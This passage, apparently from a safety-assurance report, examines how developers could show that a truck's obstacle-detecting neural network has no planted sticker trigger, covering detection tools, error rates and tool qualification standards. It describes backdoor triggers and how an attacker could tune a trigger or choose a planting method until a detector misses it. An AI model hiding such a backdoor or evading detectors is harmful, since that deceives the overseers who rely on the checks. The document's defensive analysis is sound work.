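For the first use, the coverage experiments showed that a list of active units is little help in judging whether the tests were adequate. Agogino and colleagues describe a more informative list, made of rules about combinations of units, such as "if units 12 and 40 are on and unit 7 is off, the network reports an obstacle" for the truck. Prophecy, a tool some of them helped develop, extracts such rules from a set of images, and verification software can sometimes prove that a rule holds for every input that produces the combination. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Prophecy looks for combinations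 that many images of a 9 share, which might correspond to a loop or a curve. These rules are easier to interpret than single units because each one leads to a particular output. But like a feature dictionary, Prophecy can't extract rules about stickers from images that contain none.

When a tool searches for defects, an alarm can be much stronger evidence than a clean result. If the tool produces a picture of a sticker, an engineer can add the sticker to images of obstacles and see whether the network misses them. This test shows whether the defect is real without anyone having to trust the tool. A clean result gives the engineer nothing to check, so its value depends entirely on how often the tool finds defects that exist.

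Comparing two versions unit by unit works best when the new version is a compressed copy, because each unit keeps its place. Retraining from a new random start can change which unit does what. For example, if units *h*1 and *h*2 in the three-unit network are swapped along with their connections, the activations for the input (2, 0.5) change from (2, 0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 2, 1.5), but the output is still 0.25. A unit-by-unit comparison would show a large difference between the two networks, even though they give the same output for every input.

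Agreement between outputs is also weaker evidence than it seems. If both versions gave the same answers in 3,000 encounters, they could still disagree in up to one encounter in 1,000 under the zero-failure rule. The approved version's tests supported a limit of one miss in 1,000, so the new version could miss up to one in 500. The comparison is more useful for deciding what to test again. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 also requires the person who owns the risk to have enough information about an existing model, including its known weaknesses, before anyone reuses or retrains it. The comparison could help provide this information.

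The fourth use can pick out signals that match past misses only by chance. Suppose the truck's log contains ten misses, and the network has 10,000 units that are each on for a random half of all images. About ten of those units would be on during all ten misses by chance alone. Each would look like a perfect warning signal, so engineers have to test the chosen signals on other misses. They then have to assure the monitor, and Agogino and colleagues add that it must not affect the system it monitors.

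### One claim and its defeaters

Suppose the quarry's owner worries that someone planted a sticker trigger in the network. A GSN argument from a clean search could look like this.

- G3, a goal: "Network version 7 is unlikely to ignore an obstacle because of a sticker."
- C2, a context attached to G3: "Stickers up to 10 centimetres square, on any obstacle in the ODD."
- S2, a strategy below G3: "Argument from the network's origin and a search for triggers."
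- A1, an assumption attached to S2: "A trigger in version 7 would be no harder to find than those used to validate the tool."
- G4, a goal below S2: "At most 5% of networks from comparable sources contain such a trigger." Below it is Sn2, a solution: "Audit of the supplier's data and training."
- G5, a goal below S2: "The tool detects at least 80% of sticker triggers and flags at most 10% of sound networks." Below it is Sn3: "Blind validation report."
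- G6, a goal below S2: "The tool found no trigger in version 7." Below it is Sn4: "Search report, identifying the exact file of weights."

An assessor could challenge almost every node. The defeater for G4 is that nobody has counted how many networks from such sources contain triggers, so an audit can't justify a figure of 5%. The developers could respond by showing the result for several starting figures. G5 fails if the tool's developers had already seen the triggers used to validate it. G6 could be defeated if the truck runs a compressed copy that nobody searched, or if a second run of the tool flags the same network. The developers can address these by searching the installed weights and reporting every run.

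The defeater for A1 is the most serious. An attacker who had a copy of the tool could have adjusted the trigger until the tool stopped finding it. No search report can rule this out, so the owner would have to accept the doubt or rely on a safeguard that works regardless of what the network does, such as the laser scanner.

### What a clean result is worth

The table compares two tools on 1,000 hypothetical networks, 5% of which contain a defect. One tool catches 80% of defects and the other catches 30%. Both wrongly flag 10% of the sound networks.

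| | Tool catches 80% | Tool catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, flagged | 40 | 15 |
| Defective, clean result | 10 | 35 |
| Sound, flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Sound, clean result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a defect after a clean result | 10 in 865, or 1.2% | 35 in 890, or 3.9% |

A clean result from the better tool cuts the chance of a defect to about a quarter of what it was, while one from the weaker tool hardly changes it. The false alarm rate matters much less here. Even if the better tool never raised a false alarm, the chance of a defect after a clean result would still be 1.0%.

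The detection rate is an estimate. If the supplier validated the tool on 20 defective networks and it caught 16, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If the true rate were 56%, a clean result would leave a 2.5% chance of a defect. If the tool had caught 160 out of 200, the interval would start at about 74%, and the chance of a defect after a clean result would be at most about 1.5%.

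Running the tool again may not help. If its misses were independent between runs, two clean results would reduce the chance of a defect to about 0.3%. If it misses the same defects every time, the chance stays at 1.2%.

### Why the measured rate may not carry over

Suppliers usually have to measure detection rates on defects that researchers planted, because they know of too few natural ones. A planted trigger normally works almost every time, but a defect that a network has learned from its data may appear only in some lighting or on some obstacles. Even with planted defects, TrojAI's detectors often did worse on new sets of networks.

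Attackers also choose their methods deliberately. Suppose the 80% comes from a test with equal numbers of triggers planted by five methods, and the tool catches every trigger from four of the methods and none from the fifth. An attacker who knows this will use the fifth, so the detection rate against that attacker will be zero. A clean result would then raise the chance of a defect from 5% to 5.5%, because the tool would flag some sound networks but no defective ones.

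Developers could get more realistic figures for accidental defects by keeping old versions of the network whose faults were found only in service. Someone who did not know what the faults were could then run the tool on those versions. This would produce few cases, but each would be a defect that ordinary testing had missed.

### Qualifying the tool

The tool could also have bugs. Tool qualification means showing that developers can trust a tool for the credit they claim from it. FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a user group of EUROCAE and its American counterpart RTCA, explains that qualification in aviation applies to a specific airborne system. It is necessary when developers use a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and nobody verifies the output. A compiler usually needs no qualification because developers test the program it produces. Likewise,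 the testing tool would not need qualification for producing a sticker picture that engineers have tested on real images, but it would if developers claimed credit for a search that found no problems.

The detailed requirements for tool qualification are in DO-330, which the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) includes in an acceptable means of compliance. The tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the assurance level of the airborne software. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* compares this scheme with those for the car industry and for industry in general.

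Under ISO 26262-8, developers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely someone is to notice. The answers give a tool confidence level from 1, which requires no qualification, to 3. IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools contribute nothing to the running software, T2 tools can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one, and T3 tools produce something that goes into the software. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, gives a test coverage tool as an example of T2.

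The table applies these schemes to three uses of an internal-structure tool.

| What the developers use the tool for | DO-330 | ISO 26262-8 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra search, with every other check kept | TQL-5 | Level 1 to 3, depending on whether other checks would catch what the tool misses | T2 |
| A search whose clean result justifies dropping a different check | TQL-4 for software at levels A and B, TQL-5 at C and D | Often higher than for an extra search, because fewer checks remain | T2 |
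| Producing the compressed weights that the system runs | TQL-1 to TQL-4, depending on the software's level | Level 1 to 3, depending on whether later tests would reveal an error | T3 |

Developers can easily move from the first row to the second without noticing. If the truck's developers run a trigger search and then decide that they no longer need to test with stickers, the tool has replaced another check. In aviation this could raise the tool from TQL-5, which has 14 objectives, to TQL-4, which has 38 according to Lawford's figures. But authorities currently keep learned components out of levels A and B, and at levels C and D both uses are TQL-5. IEC 61508 does not distinguish the two uses either. EL-Sayed criticises that standard for not making its tool requirements proportional to the risk. He describes a planned third edition that would also consider how easily a user could spot the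 tool's mistakes.

TQL-5 is probably too weak for a defect search. FAS describes it as "a full black box approach", which requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. This is reasonable for a coverage tool, because a tester can work out the correct result for a three-unit network by hand. A defect search has no such result to check against and has to be judged by its detection rate. A supplier could meet all 14 objectives by showing that the software does what its documentation describes, even if the method finds few real defects. The tool's stated requirements would therefore have to include the detection rate.

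Checking the tool's answers with something simpler can reduce the burden. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated qualifying a separate proof checker instead of the verifier. A coverage tool could similarly list the test image that produced each pattern, and a short program could confirm the list. This does not work when a search finds no trigger, because that result does not prove there is none.

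### What a supplier would have to show

A supplier would first need a blind validation of the tool. Someone else should prepare the defective and sound networks, use some planting methods that the tool's developers have never seen, and keep the networks private, as TrojAI's evaluators did. FAS notes that at TQL-4 and stricter levels, tools used to develop or verify the tool may need qualification too. This could include the program that plants the defects if nobody checks that the defects work.

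The results also have to be repeatable. Many of these tools start from random numbers, so two runs on the same network can give different results. If a tool catches a particular defect in 80% of runs, independently each time, a developer who runs it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result from the defective network. The search report should therefore include every run, not just one the developer chooses. Agogino and colleagues warn more generally that test results can be biased if the testers are not independent of the developers.

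Each result applies to one version of the tool and one set of weights. According to EL-Sayed, IEC 61508 requires developers to qualify every new version of a tool. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that DO-330 also requires requalification after a change, but an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier work remains valid. The developer has to prove that a new context is equivalent to the old one. A tool validated on image classifiers would need new evidence before anyone relied on it for a language model. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence expects projects to define their tools in their plans and explain how they will establish confidence in them.

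The tool needs the weights used in the deployed system. If the supplier won't hand them over, an independent assessor could run the tool on the supplier's premises. If the supplier ran the tool alone, the customer would have to trust the supplier not to substitute another network.

### Whether anyone has accepted such evidence

None of the policies, standards or projects described earlier records an authority accepting an activation coverage figure, a defect search or a feature dictionary as evidence for a safety claim. JSP 936 only suggests structural coverage, and the FAA's six model characteristics don't require it. Mathematical proofs, which use the model's weights, have progressed furthest, but only in EASA's ForMuLA research project.

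*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) proposes treating a trained model as the software's low-level requirements, so that tests of the model would satisfy most of the objectives for verifying those requirements. It acknowledges that these tests do not solve the problems of traceability and coverage, which leaves a clear gap for evidence from an internal-structure testing tool to fill.

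Formal methods are also a useful precedent. Wagner and colleagues explain that a 2011 supplement to DO-178C lets developers claim credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative method. Even then, formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes an FAA-encouraged study of whether qualifying them was feasible. Internal-structure testing has no such supplement, so a developer would presumably have to justify it separately in each project, for example in an FAA issue paper.

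### The tool, more tests or a simpler network

Much of the effort of using a tool may go into investigating the networks it flags. The better tool in the earlier calculation flags 135 of the 1,000 networks. If an engineer needs two weeks to investigate each flag, finding the 40 defects takes 270 weeks, or just under seven weeks each. If only one network in 1,000 were defective, the tool would still raise about 100 flags, and each defect would take about 250 weeks to find.

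Further ordinary testing is usually a better use of money than an internal-structure testing tool when the developers can describe what worries them. For example, if the owner is worried about stickers, a few hundred staged encounters with stickers of different colours would be cheap and easy to explain to a regulator. The tool is more useful for triggers nobody thought of, where further ordinary tests add almost nothing.

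A simpler model can reduce the need for inspection. Agogino and colleagues suggest decision trees, whose rules a person can read, and nearest-neighbour methods, which base each decision on particular training examples. These methods usually work only on limited problems and would probably perform poorly on raw camera images. A compromise is to use a neural network to process the image and a nearest-neighbour method to make the decision. When the truck failed to brake, an engineer could then see which training images the system had matched to the scene, but not why the network had represented the scene that way.

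If the quarry's owner can rely on the laser scanner and braking program alone, a search for triggers will add little to the safety case. The search is much more useful to a ministry buying a target-recognition network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust, because no simple sensor can check whether the network has identified the right vehicle.
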